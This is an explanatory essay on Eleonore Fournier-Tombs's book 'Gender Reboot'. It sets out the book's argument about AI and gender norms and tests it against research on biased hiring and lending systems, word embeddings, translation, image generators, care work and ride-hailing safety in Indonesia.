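# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs's book "Gender Reboot: Reprogramming Gender Rights in the Age of AI"

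## What is the book, and why was it written?

*Gender Reboot: Reprogramming Gender Rights in the Age of AI* (2023), by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, is a short book about gender norms and women's rights as companies and governments hand more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Palgrave Macmillan, an imprint of Springer Nature, published the 168-page paperback on 5 October 2023, according to the bookseller Late Knight Books (2023). Fournier-Tombs argues that AI systems can discriminate against women and repeat old gender roles, which could undo some of the last few decades' progress towards equality. She ties this danger to a much older problem. Women still do most of the care work, such as looking after children, which leaves them less time for careers, leadership and building technology.

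"Gender norms" here means shared expectations about how women and men should behave and what work each should do. Fournier-Tombs explained her argument about them at length in *AI, Gender Roles, and the Future of Equality*, a 2024 interview on the We Are PoWEr Podcast. The outline below draws on that interview, the publisher's description and the table of contents.

### The author

Fournier-Tombs is a Canadian and French computational social scientist from Quebec. She uses large data sets and statistical models to study societies. In the interview she describes herself as a very shy teenager who nevertheless joined the debate team and Model UN, where students play diplomats. One of her grandfathers had worked for the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. She first studied political science and moved towards data in her mid-twenties.

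An early job at the UN Development Programme seems to have set the direction of Fournier-Tombs's career. She looked after the website and data of the Human Development Report Office, which reports every year on the quality of life in different countries. Many of the researchers there were women, and she wanted the kind of job they had, so she began a doctorate. Her staff profile, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, at the Centre for Policy Research of United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research body, lists a PhD from the University of Geneva and earlier degrees from McGill, Toronto and the School of Oriental and African Studies in London.

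She later worked for the UN, development banks and universities. When the Financial Protection Forum published its profile *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, she was a data scientist advising the World Bank on COVID-19 modelling, food insecurity and crisis preparation, and had already worked for the UN's humanitarian office. She also directed an Inclusive Technology Lab at the University of Ottawa. She led a research programme on AI and gender in Southeast Asia at UNU's institute in Macau, as UNU-CPR reported when it hired her to head its work on "anticipatory action", the use of forecasts to prepare for crises. She held that post when the book appeared. She was also research lead for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to the Business Council of New York State's *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*.

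She has since left the UN system. In January 2026 New York State named her its chief AI officer, less than a year after appointing her predecessor, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *New York State replaces AI chief, names new chief digital officer*. Carnegie Council's *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, a page that includes a panel video of 3 November 2026, still lists her in that position. The job is to lead the adoption and governance of AI across the state's administration. In 2023 she was urging institutions to test their systems, and she now works inside one that has to decide which systems to use. Her views are more consequential as a result, but her appointment isn't evidence that they are correct.

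### How the book arose

The book began early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Fournier-Tombs was working full time as a consultant, with little job security, and had two children, aged nine months and four years. Like many parents of small children at the time, she and her husband looked after them during the day and worked at night.

At night, she forecast for international organisations how far and how severely COVID-19 would spread in countries already in a humanitarian crisis. This included estimating what she calls compound risks, where the disease coincides with a natural disaster, poverty or a food shortage. She found the work important but had too few hours for it, and she told the We Are PoWEr Podcast, "I started becoming angry".

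Fournier-Tombs's anger led her to question gender roles. She says that she loves spending time with her children, but objects to the expectation that women succeed at work and also do most of the care. While thinking about this, she came across the idea of AI bias, the tendency of some systems to treat groups of people differently. She noticed that organisations around the world were quickly adopting AI in many sectors, and that parts of it could harm women. She had also faced barriers in the field as a developer of AI models. The book grew out of these concerns about time, biased systems and who gets to build them.

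Fournier-Tombs's story explains the book's unusual range better than it supports the book's claims. By her account, both parents minded the children by day and worked by night, so the episode on its face shows what happens to any household that loses its childcare, not that the burden fell more heavily on her. Her experience gave her reason to ask whether women in general carry more of that burden, but answering the question requires surveys of how people spend their time.

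### Three parts and a mixed form

The book has an introduction titled "Reprogramming Gender Norms", eight chapters in three parts, and a conclusion with the same title as the book.

- The first part, Work, opens with "Woman is to Housewife as Man is to Programmer", goes on to "Rebalancing the Distribution of Unpaid Duties" and ends with "Leadership in the Public Sphere".
- The second, Being, starts with "Strength and the Power of Sport", followed by "Physical and Virtual Safety" and then by "Sexual Stereotypes and Body Image".
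- The third, Learning, has only two chapters, "Learning Gender Roles" and "Machine Learning and Collective Unintelligence".

According to the publisher's description, the parts of "Gender Reboot" deal with work, with self-image and safety, and with education. In each area, Fournier-Tombs looks at how relations between women and men have changed, and then at how that history "might be reflected" in the present difficulties of AI. At least half of the chapter titles name subjects, such as sport or unpaid duties, that people were arguing about long before anyone trained a computer on data. According to the description, the book also covers uses of AI that could help women.

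Trade listings class "Gender Reboot" as "Popular/general", and its tone is narrative. Fournier-Tombs mixes memoir of the pandemic with family history, research, interviews with experts and more personal ones. In the podcast, she says the book includes her grandmother's career, which was cut short by a rule against married women in government service. It also includes conversations with men who do care work, a division of AI's risks into three main categories, and several cases in which designers built a product around women's safety or rights. Some of her remarks on the newest AI tools appear to postdate the book, since she introduces them with the words "since then".

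This mixed form has some strengths. A family story can show that a rule existed and how it hurt one person. An interview can reveal an obstacle that no statistician had thought to count, and explain behavior that looks odd in a table. The mix also helps general readers in a way a technical paper can't, because the link between a hiring program and a sleepless parent is hard to see until somebody describes both.

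Stories and interviews cannot establish how common an obstacle is or what causes it. If several men in nursing report suspicion from friends, we know that such suspicion exists, but not how many men it keeps out of nursing. People who agree to talk to an author about an obstacle are also more likely than others to have met one. Finding out whether an AI program scores women lower requires a bias audit, which tests whether a system's results differ between groups. In the simplest version, the tester submits the same application twice, changes only the signs of the applicant's sex, and compares the scores. Memoir cannot replace such a test, so the book's case about AI is only as strong as the outside research Fournier-Tombs draws on. For readers who want to follow up that research, the book's library record lists a bibliography and an index.

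### The argument in four steps

The book's central argument is that gender norms and AI form a feedback loop. Societies hold rigid gender norms, and data about those societies reflect them. AI systems learn the norms from the data and spread them, and people who encounter the results absorb them again. Fournier-Tombs describes all four steps in the interview, without numbering them.

Fournier-Tombs's main point about gender norms is that they restrict both sexes. Women need access to the public sphere of employment and leadership, and men need access to the sphere of home and care. As long as women do all the care work, she argues, they cannot fully take up the opportunities that the law now gives them. She rejects the idea that women are naturally better at caring. She also acknowledges that much has changed. An employer once told her mother, who had applied for a senior position, that it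 did not want a woman in the job, and Fournier-Tombs thinks few employers in the West could say so today. But she cites Afghanistan as a country that has gone backwards. Since she thinks norms can move in either direction, it makes sense to ask which way a new technology pushes them.

The norms get into AI through training data, the examples from which a system learns the patterns it later applies. For example, a program that predicts which borrowers will repay learns from the records of past borrowers. Those records come from years when men earned more than women and were more likely to have paid jobs. Even if the records are accurate, the trouble starts when a lender uses that pattern to judge a woman who is applying now.

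Training then preserves the pattern. Usually, a program adjusts the system step by step until its outputs fit the examples as closely as possible, without distinguishing patterns that reflect ability from those that reflect custom. If a person's sex, or some detail that reveals it, helps to fit the old outcomes, the system will tend to use it unless the developers take steps to prevent it. One system may also serve many employers or banks, so a habit that used to vary from one manager to the next becomes uniform.

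Fournier-Tombs describes two ways AI output can harm people: discrimination and stereotyping. Discrimination is an outcome that harms people's rights because they belong to a group, such as a lower hiring score for being a woman. Her examples are recruitment software and bank loans. The main international treaty on the subject is the UN's 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women (CEDAW). Stereotyping presents a generalised belief about a group as normal, for instance by showing every nurse as a woman. Her examples are translation programs that choose "he" or "she" by occupation, and software that generates text and pictures.

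The last of her three categories of risk is not named in the interview, but a third concern runs throughout it. This concern is usually called exclusion, which means keeping people from developing, governing or benefiting from a technology. Exclusion contributes to the circle because a team without women may not notice a fault that affects women. Fournier-Tombs also considers exclusion a loss in itself, because there is money in AI and, in her view, those who control technology control society.

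Fournier-Tombs says that we begin to internalise stereotyped content when we are exposed to it. A girl who never sees a woman leader or inventor will find it harder to imagine becoming one, and a man who never sees a male nurse or a stay-at-home father will feel strange for wanting that life. Their choices then become part of the next round of data, and the cycle continues.

The idea that AI's biases feed back into people's beliefs is the most speculative part of Fournier-Tombs's argument, and she presents it as a worry. Testing a program is fairly easy, since one can run it a thousand times. Showing that its pictures change what people believe, and that the change lasts, is harder because it takes experiments on people who are also influenced by parents, schools, colleagues and television. Much of her case holds even if the effect turns out to be small, because a woman who loses a job to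 a biased score is harmed whether or not the score changes what anyone believes about women.

The claim that AI could reverse progress holds for image generators only if they draw fewer women than people would otherwise have seen, and people adjust their beliefs to match. Suppose, to take invented figures, that women are 20 per cent of a country's engineers and 20 per cent of the engineers in the pictures its people see. A generator that made 20 per cent of its engineers women might slow further change, but it would not undo any. Fournier-Tombs has a reason to expect generators to draw fewer women than that, because training data accumulate over time and so include attitudes that many people have since dropped. However, much of the text and imagery online is recent, and developers can correct a system's output after training. Researchers would have to measure which effect is stronger, and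 the answer may differ between products.

Fournier-Tombs recalls that when she was writing the book, people were only starting to discuss the idea that AI tools stereotype women, and translation programs were the standard example. Tools that generate text, images and video spread to the general public at about the time the book came out. By the 2024 interview, she thought they had made the problem far larger, calling them "very, very, very stereotypical".

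## How can AI systems discriminate against women and repeat stereotypes?

The book's third category of risk for women, after discrimination and stereotyping, is probably exclusion. Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues (2023) list these three in *Gender-sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia*, a UNU report from January 2023, the year the book appeared, and hold that all of them go against CEDAW. The third category could instead be women's physical security, which Fournier-Tombs also discusses in the interview, for instance in ride-hailing apps. Researchers find discrimination by comparing decisions about individual people, and stereotyping by examining the general picture of women that a system produces.

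### How a hiring program learns to mark women down

Fournier-Tombs's main example of discrimination is software that reads CVs and scores the applicants. Such software can score men higher without being programmed to. In an invented example, a company has kept 1,000 old applications, 100 of which contain the word "women's", as in "women's football". Its recruiters hired 5 of those 100 applicants (5 per cent) and 90 of the other 900 (10 per cent).

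1. The developers label every old CV "hired" or "rejected" and break it into words.
2. The program gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a CV to get a score, and compares the score with the label.
3. It then changes the weights to fit the labels better. CVs with "women's" succeeded half as often as the rest, so unless other words explain the gap, that word's weight falls below zero.
4. A new applicant whose CV contains the word loses points against an otherwise identical rival.

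Deleting the word may not help, because the program can instead penalize a college, a hobby or a turn of phrase that is more common among women. The penalty in this example comes from the recruiters' past choices. If they had hired 10 of the 100, the word would not have helped the program predict who was hired, however few women had applied. But some programs score people by how closely they resemble earlier applicants, and a shortage of women among those applicants is enough to lower women's scores.

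### What happened at Amazon

The best-known case is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on five unnamed people who knew the project. From 2014 a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. Its training data were ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men.

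By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its CV-rating tool was not gender-neutral when it rated candidates for technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon made the tool neutral to the terms it had found, but could not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate based on others.

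Fournier-Tombs describes the mechanism correctly but gets some details wrong. She told the We Are PoWEr Podcast that the tool was "eliminating" women's CVs, and she named the colleges as Barnard and Smith. Dastin's sources described lower ratings rather than automatic removal, and they did not name the colleges.

She also said that the bias "had an enormous impact on women", which the Reuters story does not support. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, its results were close to random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The case is good evidence that a program can pick up a bias against women from old CVs,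 but not of how many women lost jobs.

### Newer models often favour women

Amazon's tool learned from one company's files, but an employer today can give a CV to a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. Developers then adjust the model in "post-training", partly to remove prejudice. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that match CVs to job descriptions by turning the texts into numbers and comparing them. These models significantly favoured female names in only 11.1 per cent of the tests. In experiments with models that answer questions, the models have mostly favoured female candidates.

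*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models using 6,007 real American job advertisements and invented applicants. Each model had to answer yes or no to giving an applicant a telephone interview. The study ran 48,048 pairs of applicants through each model, with each pair made up of a man and a woman who were identical except for their names. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved men more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 models released since then, ten approved women more often, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

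Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 occupations, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar bias with Japanese CVs. All five models scored women higher on average, four of them by a statistically significant margin.

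These numbers do not establish a settled preference for women. When the models in Rozado's study rated each CV by itself, the gap almost disappeared. They also picked the first candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than the sex of the applicants. The results still reflected the old stereotype, since the models favoured women more strongly in occupations that already employ more women.

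Small changes to the task can also bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the models complied. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of women and Black applicants. The gaps were generally smaller for sex than for race. In one test, they picked out 63 CVs on which a model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who reads only a model's explanations will not notice the bias.

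It is unclear why the models lean this way. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suspect that post-training may have overcorrected. Gao and colleagues agree, pointing to the change between GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only earlier model in their comparison, and another experiment found that it had the opposite bias. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai report having five models score about 361,000 invented CVs out of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women about 0.45 points more than men with otherwise identical CVs. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, or the direction of the bias may depend on whether the model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no answer. Either way, the evidence that models used to favour men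 and now favour women is weaker than it looks.

An and his colleagues also found that comparing all women with all men hides racial differences. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men about 0.3 points below white men. Differences this small matter near a cut-off. They estimate that if an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, the bias would raise a white woman's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and lower a Black man's by the same amount.

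The main counter-evidence comes from India. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, showed six mid-sized open models 332,044 job advertisements and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. Most of the models preferred men, but their choices varied widely, with one choosing the woman 1.4 per cent of the time and another 87.3 per cent. When every model was adjusted to choose women half the time, most still steered women towards worse-paid jobs. The gap in advertised pay was about 9 per cent for one model, while for the most extreme model the women's jobs paid less than half as much as the men's. Because the models saw no CVs and had only the job and the candidate's sex to go on, the experiment tests stereotypes well but does not closely resemble real hiring.

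AI systems can also favour women in hiring but offer them lower pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested models that were already old when the paper appeared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Women were 14.46 per cent more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, yet most of the models offered them less money. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

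Fournier-Tombs was right that hiring software can treat people differently because of their sex. She expected this to hurt women, but in most recent tests of chat models it favors them. This is still discrimination under her team's definition, and the UNU report acknowledges that AI may put men at risk too. All these experiments took place outside real companies, and commercial products may behave differently. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

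### Do lenders' programs score men higher?

Fournier-Tombs makes a similar claim about loans. She says in the interview that research has shown algorithms rate men as more able to repay "with all other variables being equal", because the tools were trained on data from years when men earned more. This explanation is incomplete. If a program has each applicant's income, men's higher average income gives it no reason to rank a woman below a man on the same salary. A gap could still arise if the program lacks other relevant information, such as job security, and uses sex or something correlated with it instead.

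The main example Fournier-Tombs and her colleagues give is the Apple Card, a credit card launched in the United States in 2019. They write that it pre-approved men for up to ten times as much as women, all else being equal. Such stories came from couples who compared their credit limits. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi recount one in which the husband's limit was 20 times his wife's. On another application, Smith got barely half her husband's limit, with the same income and a slightly better credit score. Such cases justify an investigation, but a few couples cannot establish a pattern, and spouses who share their money can have quite different credit histories.

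New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The Apple Card should therefore no longer serve as a proven case of discrimination, but the UNU report repeated the tenfold figure almost two years later without mentioning the department's findings.

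Better evidence comes from poorer countries, where some firms analyse the data on borrowers' phones to decide on small loans. Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, interviewed 25 managers, investors and data scientists connected with such firms. They reported that fewer women than men got loans and that women's loans were smaller, even though women repaid more reliably. The developers generally left sex out of their models and assumed the data were fair.

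If women repay better, lenders may be holding them to too strict a standard. But smaller loans are easier to repay, which could also explain the difference, and Smith relied on interviews rather than loan records. Smith's interviewees also attributed part of the lending gap to fewer women seeking these loans. The study gives good reason to think that women get less credit from these apps, but it doesn't show whether a woman and a man with the same finances would get different lending decisions.

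### The arithmetic behind "housewife" and "programmer"

The title of the book's first chapter, "Woman is to Housewife as Man is to Programmer", echoes a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns each word's numbers from the words that appear near it in text, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI* explains how the researchers added and subtracted these lists. When they subtracted "man" from "king" and added "woman", the closest word was "queen". Subtracting "father" from "doctor" and adding "mother" led to "nurse".

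Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough to see how this works. Let the first number be positive for words that keep male company and negative for words that keep female company, and let the second stand for everything else about the word. Put "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (−1, 1) and "programmer" at (1, 3). Then:

programmer − man + woman = (1, 3) − (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (−1, 3)

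If "homemaker" lies at (−1, 3), it is the answer. The bias comes from the first number of "programmer", which is 1 when a neutral word would have 0, and not from the subtraction.

In a 2020 paper subtitled *Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out that the usual software for these puzzles excludes the input words from its answers. Suppose "man" is now at (0.1, 1) and "woman" at (−0.1, 1), so that the two are close together, as they tend to be in real embeddings. The sum now gives (0.8, 3). The nearest word is "programmer", at a distance of 0.2, while "homemaker" is 1.8 away. Because the software excludes "programmer", it prints "homemaker", which makes the embeddings look far more sexist than they are.

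This undermines the slogan more than the finding. One can measure the distances between words directly, without the puzzle. In the first version of the example, "programmer" is 2 units from "man" and about 2.8 from "woman". Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi recount that early studies comparing distances found systematic stereotypes about occupations, and that later work showed that methods for removing them did not fully succeed.

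### Translation, text and pictures

Translation programs reproduced such associations in their output. The Mandarin word "ta" can mean "he" or "she" when it is spoken or written in Latin letters, but an English sentence usually needs one or the other. The UNU report reprints a March 2021 test of ten short phrases. Google Translate followed stereotypes, making the investor, philosopher, programmer and captain men and using "she" for the secretary and for whoever was dancing, doing laundry or minding a child. Microsoft's translator used "he" in every phrase it managed to translate.

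A machine translator can also exaggerate the pattern in its data. If 70 per cent of the secretaries in its training text are women and it always picks the more likely pronoun, every secretary in its output will be a woman. But ten phrases from 2021 are weak evidence about the language models that people now use to translate.

Much of the evidence cited on bias in generated text is older than it looks. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, wrote in *AI is Already Rewriting Reality for Billions of People* (Inter Press Service, 2026) that when language models completed sentences about a person of a given gender, about 20 per cent of the completions were sexist or misogynistic. It gave no date for the figure and named no models. The figure seems to come from a 2024 UNESCO study, whose newest models dated from 2023. Mao, Glenn and colleagues ran a more current but narrow test in *Does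 ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026). They had ChatGPT-5 write reference letters for would-be surgeons from thirty pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, and found only subtle differences.

UN Women's article opens with an even more popular figure, that 44 per cent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias. The figure comes from Smith and Rustagi's 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which counted 59 cases of gender bias among "around 133 biased systems" from 1988 onwards. Smith and Rustagi took these cases from their public tracker, which included only systems that showed some kind of bias. The figure therefore means that 44 per cent of known biased systems were biased about gender. It doesn't measure how common gender bias is in AI, just as a list of car recalls doesn't show what share of all cars have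 bad brakes.

Fournier-Tombs's description fits image generators better. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* examined Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, and the component it uses to link words to pictures. That component associated male-looking faces more strongly with science, engineering and careers, and female-looking faces more strongly with the arts, caregiving and family. Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) reports that image generators often produce sexist stereotypes, but gives no rates for particular products. Developers change these systems often, so her description needs to be checked against each new version.

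### Do people absorb the stereotypes they see?

Fournier-Tombs also worries that people internalise such content. The most relevant experiments use search engines. In 2022, researchers reported that biased image results promoted gender bias in users and could sway hiring decisions (World Economic Forum, *Search engines have a gender bias problem*, 2022).

In 2025, Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan compared the apparent ages of women and men in content from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, and in several language models. Walsh reports for the University of California that women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, with the largest gap in high-status, well-paid jobs. This matters at work because youth suggests inexperience.

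The researchers then ran an experiment with about 500 people, some of whom searched for pictures of occupations. Those who found pictures of women in a job gave lower estimates of its workers' ages than the comparison group did, and those who found pictures of men gave higher ones. The searches also changed the age participants thought was right for a new hire. So pictures can change beliefs about work, at least briefly, and those beliefs can affect judgments about whom to hire.

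Fournier-Tombs makes a broader claim about the lives people can imagine for themselves. Guessing a stranger's age after a few minutes of searching is very different from choosing a career. The participants also looked at ordinary search results, whereas her strongest words are about generated content. People may trust a picture less when they know a machine made it, or they may stop noticing which pictures are generated.

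## Why does the book connect AI to care work, safety and who builds technology?

Learning to build AI systems takes years of study and long hours. Fournier-Tombs argues that women lack that time as long as they do most of the care work. Men then build most of the technology, and in her view the result is incomplete or unsuitable for many of the people it affects. Her remedy starts with men looking after children.

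### From the marriage bar to the motherhood penalty

The grandmother whose government career ended when she married was an analyst in what Fournier-Tombs calls the US "Secret Service" during the Second World War. A rule known as a marriage bar forced her out. Britain had one too, Fournier-Tombs told the We Are PoWEr Podcast. Governments have since dropped such rules, but the assumption behind them, that a wife's work is at home, can persist without them. Some eighty years later, no law kept Fournier-Tombs from her COVID-19 forecasts, but with two small children she did not have enough time for them.

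The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, used time-use surveys from 64 countries to estimate in 2018 that women do about 76 per cent of the world's unpaid care work. So Fournier-Tombs is right that women do most of it, though she sometimes says "all".

It is harder to establish whether this harms women's careers, because mothers may differ from other women in ways that also affect their pay. Kleven, Landais and Søgaard (2019), in *Children and Gender Inequality*, addressed this problem by following Danish parents from before the birth of their first child. Women's and men's earnings moved together until the birth. Then women's earnings dropped, and in the long run they stayed about 20 per cent behind men's. Mothers leaving work, working fewer hours and earning less per hour contributed about equally to the gap.

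The timing makes it very likely that having children caused the drop, which economists call the motherhood penalty. In a 2021 study of adoptive families, the same economists found that mothers who adopted lost almost exactly as much in the long run as mothers who gave birth, so pregnancy and breastfeeding can't be the main reason. This supports Fournier-Tombs against the view that biology alone explains the drop, but it doesn't show how many mothers cut back on paid work because others expected it and how many because they wanted to.

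### Men in caring jobs

Many of the men Fournier-Tombs interviewed for the book felt they faced discrimination in care work. Her main example is a midwife in Quebec who is, by her account, the only man in the province with that job, although many men work as obstetricians. She says he struggled to get permission to accompany women, and that people were suspicious of his motives.

He is probably Louis Maltais, who in 2018 became the first man to complete Quebec's only university course in midwifery. Maltais sounded more cheerful in CFJC Today's *Quebec’s first male midwife feeling at home in uncharted territory* (2018). He said about one woman in 20 did not want him at the birth, but most were receptive and usually became more comfortable over time. The president of the Canadian midwives' association welcomed him and wanted more midwives of any gender.

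If only 5 per cent of women turn a male midwife away, refusals can't explain why the association knew of just one other man who had trained in Canada. The main barrier probably comes earlier, when young men choose what to study. That would fit Fournier-Tombs's point about role models, though one midwife's comments to a reporter, made as a documentary about him opened, are weak evidence. The association also said that male midwives are not necessarily so rare in other countries, which suggests that custom matters a good deal.

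Fournier-Tombs says that women make up 95 to 97 per cent of staff in early childhood and elementary education. The figure fits nurseries in rich countries better than primary schools, where men are a larger minority. She wants more men in these jobs partly so that women can lead and develop technology. But a man who works in a nursery doesn't take care work off his own wife unless he also does more at home. More male carers would free women's time only indirectly, if boys who grew up around them came to see care as something men do. Parental leave for fathers would free it more directly.

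### Does care work keep women away from AI?

In *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 report from King's College London, Seo and Chung agree with Fournier-Tombs that care work leaves women less time to learn new skills, including how to use AI. Their report reviews other research and proposes a theory, so this explanation is plausible, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that across 35 European countries, the share of workers using generative AI at work was 4.1 percentage points lower among women than among men. Differences between jobs explain very little of this gap. It was 4.4 points among workers with similar education, experience, occupations and tasks, and 4.0 points after the study also accounted for industry, employment status and workplace size. The gap may be closing, since later research that the study cites found much smaller differences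 by late 2025.

Care doesn't seem to be the main explanation either, at least for personal use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that among people aged 18 to 24, 35.9 per cent of men and 22.0 per cent of women often used generative AI in their own time. The gap was 13.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for all ages, and it narrowed in older groups. If childcare were the main cause, the gap should be widest among people in their thirties, who are much more likely to have small children.

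The survey points to worry instead. The gap was 16.8 points among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health and 4.7 among those optimistic about AI. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since people who use a tool every day may stop worrying about it. Women may also have good reason to avoid using AI at work, which more free time wouldn't change. Seo and Chung describe a study in which British evaluators saw identical CVs written with AI's help. The evaluators were twice as likely to question the applicant's competence if she was a woman, and tended to see a man's use of AI as initiative.

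Using AI is also different from building it. *Bridging the Divide* (Vargas-Solar, 2025) reports that women hold about 22 per cent of AI jobs worldwide, 20.3 per cent in Germany and around 15 per cent in France. The worldwide figure is uncertain. The World Economic Forum published the same 22 per cent in 2018, and Vargas-Solar calls the available data fragmented and incomplete.

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues report that women in Indonesia earn 35 per cent of technology degrees but make up 22 per cent of the technology workforce. Women may be leaving when they have children, but the difference could also arise without anyone leaving if fewer women studied technology a generation ago. Researchers would have to follow one group of graduates through their careers to find out. More than half of the gap between women's share of the workforce and an equal share already exists at graduation, before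 most women have children. Care may well push some women out of AI work, but it can't be the only reason so few are in it.

### What happened at Gojek

Fournier-Tombs's main example of designing for women's safety is Gojek, an Indonesian app for booking cars and motorcycle taxis. She says women who used it suffered sexual violence and kidnappings, and calls these "real security risks from this AI tool". After heavy criticism, the company let passengers share their trips with family and friends, and improved its biometric checks on drivers. It treated women's safety as a core part of the business, and she says "it really changed things a lot".

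This account of real assaults blurs two companies, Gojek and its rival Grab. The case study in the UNU report covers both, and the kidnapping it describes was by a Grab driver. Most of the cases in one of its sources, a VICE article, also involve Grab. In Surabaya, a Grab motorcycle driver took a woman down a dark, unfamiliar road and allegedly groped her, and she leapt off and ran. The one Gojek passenger in the article fell asleep in a car from Jakarta's airport in 2018 and woke to find the driver groping her. He then tried to rape her.

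Grab also seems to have moved first. It launched an emergency hotline and trip sharing about five months before Gojek, after criticism of how it had handled a harassment complaint, and it already required drivers to pass a face check, as The Jakarta Post (2019) reported. Gojek announced its own trip sharing and emergency button after a customer allegedly raped a massage therapist he had booked through the app, according to Mulia in *Go-Jek launches initiatives to prevent sexual harassment in Indonesia*. That case involved a worker rather than a passenger, although Gojek said it had done the research for the changes earlier. New transport ministry rules required the emergency button.

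Trip sharing sends a passenger's chosen contacts the driver's name, number plate, route and expected arrival time. The emergency button alerts the company, which checks the report and sends help. For the face check, a driver takes a selfie when logging in or before accepting a job, and software compares it with the registered driver's face. Grab also times the selfie, because a delay can mean that the account's owner has rented it to someone else. When Gojek introduced its check, the company told KrASIA that it was meant to prevent fraud and account misuse. Gojek also said, in a statement in Djawanews, that customers would feel safer.

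A face check can keep a stranger from driving under somebody else's name, but it can't stop a registered driver from assaulting a passenger. The UNU report mentions women who reported abuse by drivers whose names were known. The check may still deter some drivers, since the police can more easily arrest a man they can identify. They had the Surabaya driver in custody within a day.

### Did the changes work, and was AI the danger?

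The available figures do not show that Gojek's changes reduced assaults. In 2019 the company said that sexual harassment made up about 0.001 per cent of the complaints it received. For the first eleven months of 2024, it said that accidents and incidents causing injuries were about 1 per cent of all reports, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). The two figures measure different things, and neither is a rate per trip. Tempo's *UN Women Praises Gojek's Efforts to Assure Women's Safety* reported that UN Women commended the company's efforts, but UN Women had not tested their effect. Testing Fournier-Tombs's claim would require the number of assaults per million trips before and after each change, ideally from a source other than the company.

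Counts of complaints also leave out women who don't report. One Grab driver told UNFPA Indonesia, the UN population agency's local office, that she had been harassed several times but hadn't reported it because she feared her app rating would drop. VICE mentions a passenger whose attacker made her give him five stars while she was still in the car. A safety feature that encouraged women to report could even increase complaints while assaults fell.

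AI had little to do with the original danger. A woman would still have been alone with a stranger who controlled where they went if a telephone operator, rather than an algorithm, had assigned the driver. The service did add some risks, but these were problems of hiring and management. AWARE (2020), a women's rights group in Singapore, argued that customers tend to trust ride-hailing companies to have vetted their drivers, and the rating systems could penalize women for complaining. The clearest use of AI was the face check, which was part of the remedy.

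Harassment was also common on Indonesian transport unconnected to apps. *Public Transportation, A Breeding Ground for Sexual Harassment in Public Spaces* (Pusparisa, 2019) reported that 46.8 per cent of respondents to a 2019 survey by a coalition of campaign groups said they had experienced it on public transport. Among women, buses accounted for about 35 per cent of cases, minibuses for 30 per cent and motorcycle taxis for roughly 4 per cent, according to VOI's *Who Said Sexual Harassment Only Happens To Women?*. These figures don't show that motorcycle taxis are safer, because the survey did not adjust for how often women use each kind of transport.

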